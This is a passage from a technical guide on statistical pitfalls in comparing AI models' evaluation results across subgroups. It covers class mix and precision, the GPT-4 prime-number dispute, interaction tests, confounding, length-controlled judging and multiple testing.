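$$\text{estimate} = \text{overall gap} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + SE^2} \times (\text{measured gap} - \text{overall gap})$$

Here σ<sub>true</sub> is the standard deviation of the true gaps between slices. Suppose it is 3 points. For a slice of 25 photographs, the estimate keeps only 14% of the measured gap's distance from the overall gap, so a measured gap of 22 points becomes 4.8. For a slice of 2,500, it keeps 94%, so a measured gap of 7 points becomes 6.7 and ranks above the smaller slice's gap. The analyst can estimate σ<sub>true</sub> by subtracting the expected noise from the observed variation, though the result is imprecise when most slices are small.

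*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) recommends a simpler check, which is to re-examine the pattern while excluding more and more of the small slices. A pattern that disappears as soon as the smallest slices are excluded was probably noise. Significance tests don't remove the need for such checks. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations that its test was poorly calibrated in very small subgroups, which made the p-values there unreliable.

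### Class mix changes precision

The gap inside a slice can also differ from the gap elsewhere because the slice contains a different mix of right answers. This is clearest for a detector, a model that flags cases as positive, such as scans that show a tumour. Suppose the baseline and the new model both find 90% of the positives. The baseline raises a false alarm on 5% of the negatives and the new model on 2%. Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct. If π is the share of positives among all the cases,

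$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false alarm rate}}$$

| Share of cases that are positive | Baseline's precision | New model's precision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 97.8% | 3.1 points |
| 5% | 48.6% | 70.3% | 21.7 points |

In 10,000 cases from the general public, where 5% are positive, each detector finds 450 of the 500 positives. The baseline also raises 475 false alarms among the 9,500 negatives, and the new model raises 190. In 10,000 cases from hospital patients, where half are positive, there are only 5,000 negatives and ten times as many correct alerts, so false alarms have little effect on precision. Each detector has the same detection and false-alarm rates in both groups, but an analyst who compared the models' precision in each group would still report that the new model is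 especially strong in the general public.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of positives and negatives, because it is an average of a detector's accuracy on each, weighted by how common each is (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, *Performance metrics in machine learning*, 2026). The accuracy gap between these two detectors is therefore 1.5 points when half the cases are positive and about 2.9 points when 5% are. If the new model were better on negatives and worse on positives, a different mix could change which model is more accurate. Baygin and colleagues also give an extreme case, in which 1% of cases are positive. A rule that never raises an alert is then 99.0% accurate, while a useful screening model that finds 80% of the positives is only 94.9% accurate.

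Sutariya and Petersen ran into this problem when they trained a classifier to recognise malignant skin lesions and compared its accuracy between groups of patients and body sites. Several differences were statistically significant, but they seemed to come mainly from how common malignant lesions were in each group. The AUC, which does not depend on how common they are, did not differ significantly. Some groups were small, so the comparison might have missed modest real differences.

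Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on a detector that was already in use. It scanned stock-index futures for the sudden price moves that follow economic announcements, and the researchers had the official announcement dates to check it against. Ordinary price movements pass the detector's threshold 36% of the time, because the threshold was set at ten times the typical one-second price change but the detector measured moves over two minutes.

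| Where the detector searched | Share of dates with a real announcement | Share of detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| The US central bank's meeting calendar | 100% | 0% |
| First Fridays of the month, for employment figures | 82% | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month, for inflation figures | 10.5% | 81.7% |

A team that checked the detector on the two upper rows would have expected a precision of about 95%, but on the third row it was 18.3%. The formula gives a close 17.7%, although Huang and colleagues calculated this using the detection rate they had measured in that same group. A test with almost no negatives gives very little information about false alarms.

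### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

In 2023, a test set containing only one class of question led to a public dispute about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions by asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime and telling the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and its average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

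All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored 0%. Comparing wins and losses could not have revealed this, because "prime" had a background rate of 100% and so an enrichment of 1 among both.

A critique called *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Each was the product of two primes, lay in the same range of 1,000 to 20,000 and had no factor below 30, so the model could not recognise it from its last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. The two versions of GPT-3.5 did the reverse. The critics concluded that all four versions were guessing. They pointed to a March reply that listed every possible factor of 19,997 and declared that none divided it, without doing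 any of the divisions.

Chen and colleagues then revised their test. They kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites drawn at random from the same range. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper prints the sum as 49.9% + 48.8% = 99.7%.) It was therefore right on 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes. If the March version was still right on 97.6% of the primes, it must have been right on about 70.4% of the composites to reach 84.0% overall. With these rates, the result for any other mix of primes and random composites follows by arithmetic:

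| Test set | March version | June version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 points |
| Half primes, half random composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |
| Every number from 1,000 to 20,000 (11% primes), calculated | 73.4% | 89.1% | +15.7 points |

On the natural mix, the June version would have come out ahead, just by answering "composite" nearly every time.

Balancing the classes removed the advantage of this habit, but it did not settle the argument, because the two sides had used different composites. More than half of the random composites are even, and the last digit alone is enough to rule out numbers such as 16,450 and 9,175. About two thirds of all composites in the range end in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8. A rule that looked only at the last digit would get every prime and two thirds of the random composites right. Its accuracy on the revised test would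 be about 84%, almost exactly the March version's score. This doesn't show that GPT-4 used such a rule, but a model can score 84% without testing for primality. Only about 5% of the composites in the range have no factor below 30, so the random sample contained few of the kind that the critics had used. On a balanced test with the critics' composites, both versions would score close to 50%, with hardly any change between them.

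Both sides were partly right. The March version could separate primes from easy composites, and the June version, given the same prompt, did not. The critics' evidence suggests that neither could do it when the numbers were hard. It is still unclear whether the June version had lost an ability, because it answered without showing any working. The critics distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt, and accept that a change in behaviour can break products that depend on the model. In Scientific American, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton suggested that later training might have included fewer primes and moved GPT-4's default answer from "yes" to "no", but described this as speculation.

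### Reporting by class, reweighting and matching

Reporting each class separately is the simplest remedy and would have prevented most of the confusion over GPT-4. The March version was right on 97.6% of primes and 70.4% of composites, and the June version on 2.4% and 99.8%, which shows that the June version had shifted to calling almost every number composite. For the two detectors, the analyst would report a 90% detection rate for both and false alarm rates of 5% and 2%, which stay the same whatever the mix of classes.

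If a team needs one number, it can use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, which does not depend on the mix of classes. Many teams instead use the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate and so depends on the mix. The baseline detector's F1 is 92% when half the cases are positive and 63% when 5% are. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using F1 to choose language models as judges, and notes that averaging the F1 scores of both classes doesn't solve the problem.

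Treating all classes equally also gives a tiny class as much influence as a large one. Baygin and colleagues describe a three-class example with 89.0% accuracy but an average F1 across classes of 70.7%. The smallest class, with 50 of the 1,000 cases, had an F1 of 44.4%. That may be a real weakness, but a rate based on 50 cases can easily be off by 10 points. Reporting by class also doesn't help when the examples within a class differ, as the two sets of composites did.

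Reweighting answers a different question, which is how the models would compare on some other mix. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) recalculates precision for a fixed reference share of positives, π₀, by multiplying the number of false alarms by

$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}$$

Converting the 5% test to a 50% reference multiplies the number of false alarms by 0.0526. The baseline's 475 false alarms become 25, and its precision becomes 450 / (450 + 25) = 94.7%, as shown in the upper row of the detector table.

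The same method works for any recorded property. A company whose cameras take 40% of their photographs at night can give the night gap a weight of 0.4 and the day gap a weight of 0.6. The new model's expected lead is then 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.0 points, compared with 2.0 on the test set. The 95% interval is wider, at ±1.2 points compared with ±0.7 for the unweighted gap, because the estimate depends heavily on only 1,000 night photographs. Reweighting cannot replace missing examples, so it could not have corrected a test with 500 primes and no composites.

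Reweighting can also show whether a group's unusual result comes from its make-up. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) reweight the whole population to match a group's distribution of some variable, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. If the two agree, the variable accounts for the group's difference. On US census data, people's recorded characteristics explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups for models predicting income, but generally not for models predicting whether people had public health insurance.

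The right variable to weight by depends on assumptions about how the data arose. Pfohl and colleagues show that weighting by the true class is enough only if the examples within each class are alike across groups and the model doesn't use group membership as an input. The prime-number tests don't meet the first condition, because a random composite is a very different question from a composite without small factors. They add that agreement after reweighting doesn't prove that a model serves a group well, because a badly fitted model can pass the same check.

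Matched controls deal with differences within a class by comparing similar examples. For each night photograph, the analyst looks for a daytime photograph of the same kind of object at about the same size and distance, then compares the average margins of the two sets. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026), which applies matching to medical treatments, notes that it limits guesswork about regions where the two groups barely overlap. Matching does this by discarding examples without a counterpart, so it will miss the new model's biggest gains if they are on night scenes with no daytime equivalent.

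According to *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching* (2026), a simple difference in averages is enough when the matches are exact. But exact matches quickly become scarce as the number of properties grows. A popular shortcut is to match only on the estimated probability that an example belongs to the group. The paper cites research in which discarding more and more of the worst matches under this method eventually made the two sets less alike.

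For the prime-number test, a matched control would be a composite of similar size with no small factors. Chen and colleagues' example of a prime, 17,077, could be paired with 17,057, which is 37 × 461. Both end in 7, and a model would get credit only for classifying both correctly. A model that always gave the same answer would score zero. However, the result would no longer predict accuracy on numbers drawn at random, most of which are even or divisible by 3 or 5.

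## Testing whether the gap differs between subgroups

The new model leads by 11 points on the 1,000 night photographs and by 1 point on the 9,000 daytime ones. The gap difference is the gap inside a slice minus the gap outside it, so it is 10 points for the night photographs. Statisticians call it an interaction because the effect of switching models depends on another factor, here the time of day. The analyst needs its standard error to judge whether chance could have produced it.

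The night photographs include 155 wins and 45 losses, so their margins have a variance of 0.200 − 0.11² = 0.188. For the daytime photographs, with 645 wins and 555 losses, the variance is 0.133. The two groups have no photographs in common, so the variances of their averages add:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.188}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.133}{9{,}000}} \approx 0.0142$$

The 95% interval for the gap difference is therefore 10 plus or minus 2.8 points, or about 7.2 to 12.8. More than 90% of the variance comes from the night photographs, so testing more daytime ones would hardly narrow the interval.

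The formula requires groups that do not overlap. *Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) warns against using it to compare a subset with the whole group. An analyst who subtracts the overall gap of 2 points from the night gap gets 9 instead of 10, because the night photographs also raise the overall gap.

### Two hypotheses and two shuffles

An analyst can also test a gap by shuffling the data many times in a way that wouldn't change the distribution of results if the hypothesis being tested were true. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. The right way to shuffle depends on the hypothesis.

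If the two models are equally good, swapping their names on any photograph should make no difference, so a margin of +1 could just as easily have been −1. The analyst therefore tosses a coin for each margin to decide whether to flip its sign, recalculates the gap, and repeats this 10,000 times. For the full test set, the recalculated gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, so the observed gap of 2.0 points would be very unlikely if the models were equally good. With right/wrong scores, this is the same as the exact version of McNemar's test.

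If the gap is the same everywhere, the label "night" should be unrelated to the margins. To test this, the analyst keeps the margins fixed and repeatedly assigns the 1,000 "night" labels to photographs at random. The overall gap stays at 2.0 points in every shuffle, while the gap differences average zero, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points. The observed difference of 10 points is eight standard deviations from zero.

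Flipping signs within the night slice tests only whether the new model is better at night. If the new model were 2 points better on every kind of photograph, this test would give a significant result for any large enough slice. *Model ChangeLists* used this kind of test, comparing each slice's change with zero.

Shuffling labels also assumes that the margins inside and outside the slice have the same spread as well as the same average. Cluttered photographs break this assumption, because the two models disagree on 30% of them and on only 10% of the others. The shuffled gap differences have a standard deviation of 0.93 points, while the true standard error is 1.27, so a nominal 5% test would give a false positive about 15% of the time if the gaps were equal in the population. To correct this, the analyst should divide the gap difference by its standard error, recalculated in each shuffle,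 and compare these ratios instead. When a test set contains several pictures of one scene, the analyst should also flip or shuffle whole scenes.

### A significant gap beside an insignificant one

The clutter example also shows why comparing p-values doesn't work. The gap is 2.0 points in both the cluttered photographs and the others. In the cluttered group, the new model has 320 wins and 280 losses, for a McNemar's test p-value of about 0.10. In the other group, it has 480 wins and 320 losses, and the p-value is far below 0.001. An analyst comparing these p-values might report that the new model is better only on uncluttered scenes. The p-values differ because the cluttered group is smaller and its margins vary more, which makes its gap less certain.

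Medical researchers have made this mistake for decades, usually when they ask whether a drug works better for some patients than for others. Matthews and Altman's 1996 note *Interaction 2* describes a trial of steroids given to pregnant women to prevent breathing problems in newborns. Among women with pre-eclampsia, a disorder that raises blood pressure, the treatment reduced the share of affected babies by 6.1 percentage points (p = 0.57). Among the other women, the reduction was 6.2 points (p = 0.021). The benefit was practically identical, and the p-values differed largely because only 66 of the 595 women had pre-eclampsia.

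Two estimates can look quite different, with only one statistically significant, even when the difference between them is not significant. Altman and Bland use trials of hormone replacement therapy, which reduced the risk of fractures by 33% in younger women (p = 0.03) and by 12% in older women (p = 0.22). The test for a difference between these two effects gives a p-value of 0.2. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) uses two experiments of the same size, one with a p-value of 0.2 and the other with 0.005. Their estimates are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero, but the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

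Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is no substitute for the test either. If two gaps are equally precise, their 95% intervals overlap until the gaps are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already significant.

Gap differences are hard to detect. In the invented test set, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap difference of about 3.5 points in a slice of 1,000 photographs with typical margins. For a slice of 100, the difference must be about 10.5 points. If the gap differs between two halves of a test set by as much as the overall gap, detecting that difference takes four times as many examples as detecting the overall gap. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026) note in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* that researchers sometimes raise the significance threshold from 5% to 10% for this reason, and say that researchers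 should agree on this in advance.

A statistically insignificant difference in the gap doesn't prove that the gap is the same in every subgroup. For cluttered scenes, the estimated difference is zero, but the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +2.5 points, so the new model could have no lead on those scenes or twice its average lead.

### Points, proportions and ceilings

Whether two gaps differ can depend on how the analyst measures them. If the new model reduces the error rate from 2% to 1% on an easy slice and from 40% to 36% on a hard one, the absolute reduction is larger on the hard slice (4 percentage points versus 1), but the relative reduction is larger on the easy slice (50% versus 10%).

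| Measure | Easy slice | Hard slice | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 1 point | 4 points | Hard |
| Share of the baseline's errors removed | 50% | 10% | Easy |
| Relative increase in accuracy | 1.0% | 6.7% | Hard |
| Reduction in the odds of an error | 51% | 16% | Easy |

All four rows describe the same results. Medical researchers use the term "effect measure modification" to make clear that the answer depends on the measure. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) gives an example in which a risk factor adds 5 points to the risk in each of two groups, which doubles the risk in one group and raises it by a third in the other.

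The choice of measure can decide whether a result is significant. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, reanalysed a British trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. Among infants with strong signs of a problem, the scans reduced the share who were later treated from 97% to 68%. Among those with moderate signs, the share fell from 32% to 28%. The test for a difference between the groups gives a p-value of 0.14 if it compares risk ratios, and below 0.001 if it compares risk differences or odds ratios. A 28-point reduction in the moderate group would have left only about 4% of its infants treated.

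White and Elbourne recommend choosing, before looking at the results, the scale on which the effect is most likely to be the same in every group. If the new model is expected to fix about the same share of the baseline's mistakes in every group, the share of errors removed is the natural choice. Percentage points are better for finding where the overall gap comes from, because the overall gap is the average of the group gaps, weighted by group size. Proportions do not add up in this way. Reporting both is often worthwhile, and *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* also recommends looking at both kinds of scale.

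A change of scale can make a difference between two improvements disappear, but if the new model is less accurate than the baseline on a subgroup, it is worse there by every measure in the table.

On the easy slice, the new model could not have gained 4 points, because the baseline made errors on only 2% of the examples. Because of this ceiling effect, a slice where the baseline is nearly perfect can show a large decline but never a large improvement. There is a similar floor effect on very hard examples, where both models fail and every margin is zero. A search that ranks slices by points will tend to find the new model's gains on examples of medium or high difficulty, even if it improved proportionally as much on easy ones. A score with finer steps, such as log loss, can still show improvement on examples that both models get right.

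### When two properties overlap

In the invented test set, 700 of the 1,400 blurred photographs were taken at night. The gap is 6.0 points for the blurred photographs and 1.35 for the sharp ones. If blur does not affect how often the models disagree, the standard error of this 4.65-point difference is about 1.15 points. The difference is therefore highly significant, even though blur does not contribute to the new model's lead.

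| | Photographs | Wins minus losses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, blurred | 700 | 77 | 11 points |
| Night, sharp | 300 | 33 | 11 points |
| Day, blurred | 700 | 7 | 1 point |
| Day, sharp | 8,300 | 83 | 1 point |

The gap is 11 points at night and 1 point by day, whether the photograph is blurred or not. Blurred photographs have a larger overall gap because half of them were taken at night, compared with 3.5% of the sharp ones. This is confounding, where one property appears to matter because it often occurs with another that does. The four common ways to handle confounding all require a record of both properties.

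**Stratification** means comparing blurred and sharp photographs separately at night and by day, as in the table. The blur difference is zero both times. Combining the two comparisons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the data still allow for a real blur difference of up to 2.5 points in either direction.

**Standardisation** reweights both groups to the same mix of night and day photographs before comparing them. With the test set's mix, which is 10% night, the gap is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.0 points for both blurred and sharp photographs. Standardising the night and day groups to the same mix of blurred and sharp photographs leaves their gaps at 11 points and 1 point.

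**Regression** predicts each photograph's margin from its properties:

$$m = a + b \cdot \text{night} + c \cdot \text{blurred} + d \cdot (\text{night} \times \text{blurred})$$

Each property is 1 if the photograph has it and 0 if not. The fitted values, in points, are *a* = 1, *b* = 10, *c* = 0 and *d* = 0. If the analyst leaves out the night terms, the coefficient for blur becomes 4.65. The coefficient *d* measures how much the night advantage changes when a photograph is also blurred. Its standard error is about 3.3 points, so even with this fairly large test set, the analyst can only rule out changes of more than about 6.5 points.

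The margin is a difference between two models, so *b* is an interaction between model and time of day, and *d* involves three factors. *Investigating Heterogeneity of Effects and Associations Using Interaction Terms* warns that interactions among three or more factors are very difficult to interpret. When there are many properties, analysts usually include only a few product terms, which assumes that the other properties have the same effect in every combination. Some analysts instead use logistic regression to predict whether each model is right. Its interaction coefficients compare odds, so this method may find a difference where a comparison in points finds none, or the reverse.

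**Shuffling within strata** adapts the label shuffle by shuffling the "blurred" labels separately among the night photographs and the daytime ones. Each shuffle keeps 700 blurred photographs at night and 700 by day, and the shuffled gap differences centre on 4.65 points, which is the observed value. Shuffling the "night" labels separately within the blurred and the sharp photographs gives differences that centre on 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The observed difference of 10 points is far outside this range, so the night difference remains after adjusting for blur.

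All four methods depend on having enough photographs in each cell. If every blurred photograph had been taken at night and every sharp one by day, no calculation could separate the effect of blur from the effect of time of day, and the team would have to collect blurred daytime photographs or sharp night ones.

### Models scored on different mixes

Confounding can also reverse the sign of a gap, which is called Simpson's paradox. In an example with different numbers from the main test set, the new model beats the baseline on both easy and hard photographs, but each model was tested on a different set of 10,000 photographs.

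| | Baseline | New model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy photographs | 8,100 of 9,000 (90%) | 4,600 of 5,000 (92%) | +2 points |
| Hard photographs | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 3,000 of 5,000 (60%) | +10 points |
| All photographs | 8,600 of 10,000 (86%) | 7,600 of 10,000 (76%) | −10 points |

The new model looks 10 points worse overall because half of its photographs were hard, compared with a tenth of the baseline's. If both models were tested on the new model's mix, the new model would lead by 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 points. That harder mix would lower the baseline's accuracy from 86% to 70%, a drop of 16 points, so the overall gap is 6 − 16 = −10 points.

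This reversal cannot happen when both models run on the same examples. The overall gap is then an average of the slice gaps, weighted the same way for both models, so it must lie between the smallest and largest slice gaps. If both models had been tested on the baseline's set, the gap would have been 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 points. The reversal can become possible again without a team noticing, for example if they drop the examples on which a model timed out and average the rest separately for each model. Counting only examples with a score for both models, or counting a timeout as a wrong answer, prevents this.

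Using the same examples does not help if one of the systems changes partway through. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of merging several models' answers to 100 research questions. One used two steps, with a written analysis in between, and the other used one. The two-step method scored 1.87 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 3.48. But the service that ran the merging model reported the same version label for all the two-step answers and only 68 of the one-step answers. On those 68 questions, the two-step method scored 1.69 points lower, with an interval of −2.80 to −0.62.

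These figures imply that the two-step method led by about 9.4 points on the other 32 questions. Wu and colleagues chose this split after seeing the data, and they note that the labels do not show whether the underlying model differed. The result is still a good reason to doubt that the extra step caused the overall gain.

Pooling can also create a misleading correlation. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines components inside a language model whose activity is meant to indicate unfair answers. Across all the answers, this activity had a correlation of −0.76 with answer length. But the answers came from groups given different instructions, and average length differed about 38-fold between groups. The pooled correlation reflected this difference, and the researchers rejected their prediction, made before the experiment, that the components were tracking length.

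### Adjusting for the length of an answer

Answer length is an output property, so unlike blur or darkness, it depends on the model. Medical researchers make the same distinction. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, a plan for assessing published trials, has reviewers record whether each subgroup is defined by something known before treatment or by a later event that the treatment may have influenced.

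Length matters because judges tend to prefer longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied model judges of medical answers. On one test, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better among answers to the same question scored by the same judge, after controlling for which model wrote them. Human voters showed a similar tendency in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), where an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

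#### How length control works

AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

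$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\text{model} + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right) + \text{instruction}\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term measures how good the tested model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities. Suppose that for a typical instruction the length term is 0.5 and the other two add up to −0.1. The ordinary win probability is logistic(0.4), or 60%, and the length-controlled one is logistic(−0.1), or 47.5%.

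Length control made the test harder to manipulate. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when the model was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. With length control, the two rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The correlation with human rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase had a p-value of 0.07, so it is weaker evidence than the change in win rates.

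Dubois and colleagues also added a mild penalty on the size of the length coefficient. Without it, a developer could cut off the model's answers to instructions it handled badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to the short length, and the length-controlled win rate would rise.

#### Current practice

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar method in 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe adding four style features to the regression that ranks the models: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. They divide the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, so a 20-token difference counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest effect. When the regression included these features, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading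 models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Other rankings now use versions of this method. *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of models by clinicians, also controls for whether an answer includes citations. Scale AI controls for loading time as well. When Scale AI controlled for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth. Developers also use length control to test training methods. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports both standard and length-controlled scores on Arena-Hard, so readers can see whether the ranking of the methods depends on the adjustment.

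The effect of length can differ between slices. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on answers by models that can search the web. The length coefficient was 0.334 overall but 0.156 for simple factual questions, so a single coefficient would adjust too much on simple factual questions and too little on some others. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site turned off style control by default for its search ranking in August 2025 while it studied these differences.

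#### When length is part of quality

Adjusting for length may remove part of what makes an answer better, whereas adjusting for blur removes a distortion. A model that explains an extra step or covers an exception will usually write more. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested the objection by separating length from information. When they repeated a GPT-4 answer three times, adding length but no information, it won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that judges mainly reward the extra information in longer answers. A prompt they wrote to ask for relevant, logical and detailed answers raised GPT-4's ordinary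 win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%.

One proposal is to compare each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. This is stratification by length, and as with blurred photographs, there may be few comparable cases. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested medical versions of several open models against the originals. One version won 75.3% of all its comparisons but only 59.5% of those with answers of similar length, which suggests that part of its lead came from writing longer answers. But for four of the models, including this one, only 6 to 50 questions had answers of similar length. With 50 questions, the standard error of a win rate is about 7 percentage points.

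Regression does not solve this problem. If one model's answers are almost always much longer, the result at equal length has to be estimated from very few examples or none. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check for this, and casts doubt on its own length-controlled result for a model whose answers were on average 1,883 characters longer than those of the model it was built from. The paper suggests prompting the models for shorter or longer answers to supply the missing examples.

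Experiments that change length directly are more informative, though changing an answer's length often changes its content. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better answer was also longer 99.3% of the time, so the researchers could not tell from the votes whether quality or length mattered. They then generated new answers so that the weaker one in each pair was longer, and had the same people judge the new pairs. They still concluded that they could not separate a bias towards length from real quality, since the longer versions might contain more useful analysis.

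Mathematics questions allow a cleaner test because the researcher can check whether an answer is correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares a concise correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect answer to each question. By its standard, length alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer, though judges need not ignore length altogether. For open-ended questions without an answer key, an outside measure of quality can serve as a check. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses about 137,000 votes from a French government-backed site and compares both the original and adjusted rankings with other leaderboards, instead of assuming that the adjusted ranking is better.

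## Searching for a subgroup and testing it on the same examples

The gap between the two models differs by 10 points from night to day photographs, and that difference is seven standard errors from zero. Its p-value assumes that the analyst picked "night" before seeing any results. An analyst who tries forty properties and reports the best one has run forty tests, and the best result tends to look impressive even if none of the properties matters.

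Suppose we test forty properties that are independent of one another and unrelated to which model does better. At the 5% level, the forty tests give two false findings on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) cites a brain-imaging study that found active regions in a dead salmon. The apparent activity disappeared after a standard correction for the number of tests.

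The same arithmetic applies to evaluations of AI models. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) ran 720 paired tests to see whether four language models did better or worse on MMLU subjects under different personas. Five differences were significant, and two remained significant after a correction. If the tests used the usual 5% level, chance alone could have produced an average of up to 36 significant differences.

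Tests are harder to count when an analyst picks the subgroup by reading examples. An analyst who reads 100 wins, notices that many are dark and tests only darkness has formally run one test. But the analyst would have tested reflections or animals if those had stood out instead, so the number of candidate subgroups is large and unknown.

### The winning slice looks better than it is

Searching also inflates the measured difference. If forty slices of 1,000 photographs each have a true gap difference of zero, and each measured difference has a standard error of about 1.25 points, the highest of the forty is 2.7 points on average. Searching exaggerates real differences too. If a slice has a true gap difference of 2 points, its test is significant about 36% of the time, and in those cases the measured difference averages 3.3 points.

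*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies this "winner's curse" in experiments where a company tries several options and launches the best. One remedy is cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data, measures it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. In the paper's simulations, cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate was the best choice when one option was much better than the others.

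Ordinary confidence intervals fail in the same circumstances. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a decision tree that divides data into groups, then computed a standard 90% interval for the average in a group. With no real signal, the intervals contained the true average only 36% of the time. With a strong signal, they contained it 91% of the time, because the tree then finds nearly the same groups regardless of the noise. The night difference is strong enough to resemble the second case, since its p-value stays below one in a billion even when multiplied by 40.

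### Circular tests

The extreme case is to select examples by their margin and then test the margin on those examples. Suppose two models are equally accurate, with 700 wins and 700 losses. An analyst selects the 100 wins with the largest margins and runs McNemar's test on them. With 100 wins and no losses, the p-value is about 10⁻³⁰. The selection rule guarantees this result whenever there are at least 100 wins.

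A less obvious version of this mistake is to split the examples by the baseline's own score. In the invented test set, the new model leads by 40 points on the 2,000 photographs that the baseline gets wrong and trails by 7.5 points on the 8,000 that it gets right. A retrained copy of the baseline would produce the same kind of pattern, because the baseline cannot win on a photograph that it got wrong. The split is therefore not evidence that the new model is especially good at hard photographs. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe an equivalent mistake in neuroscience, where researchers group neurons by their initial activity and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter, which noise alone can produce. The analyst can avoid this circularity by using people's ratings or the results of an unrelated third model to define "hard".

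An analysis can be circular even if it uses a test set. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues scanned people who were looking at pictures and performing one of two tasks, and used software to predict the task and the type of picture from the brain activity. Before splitting the data into training and test halves, they used all of it to choose the locations in the brain whose response differed significantly between any two conditions. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were just as accurate when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers.

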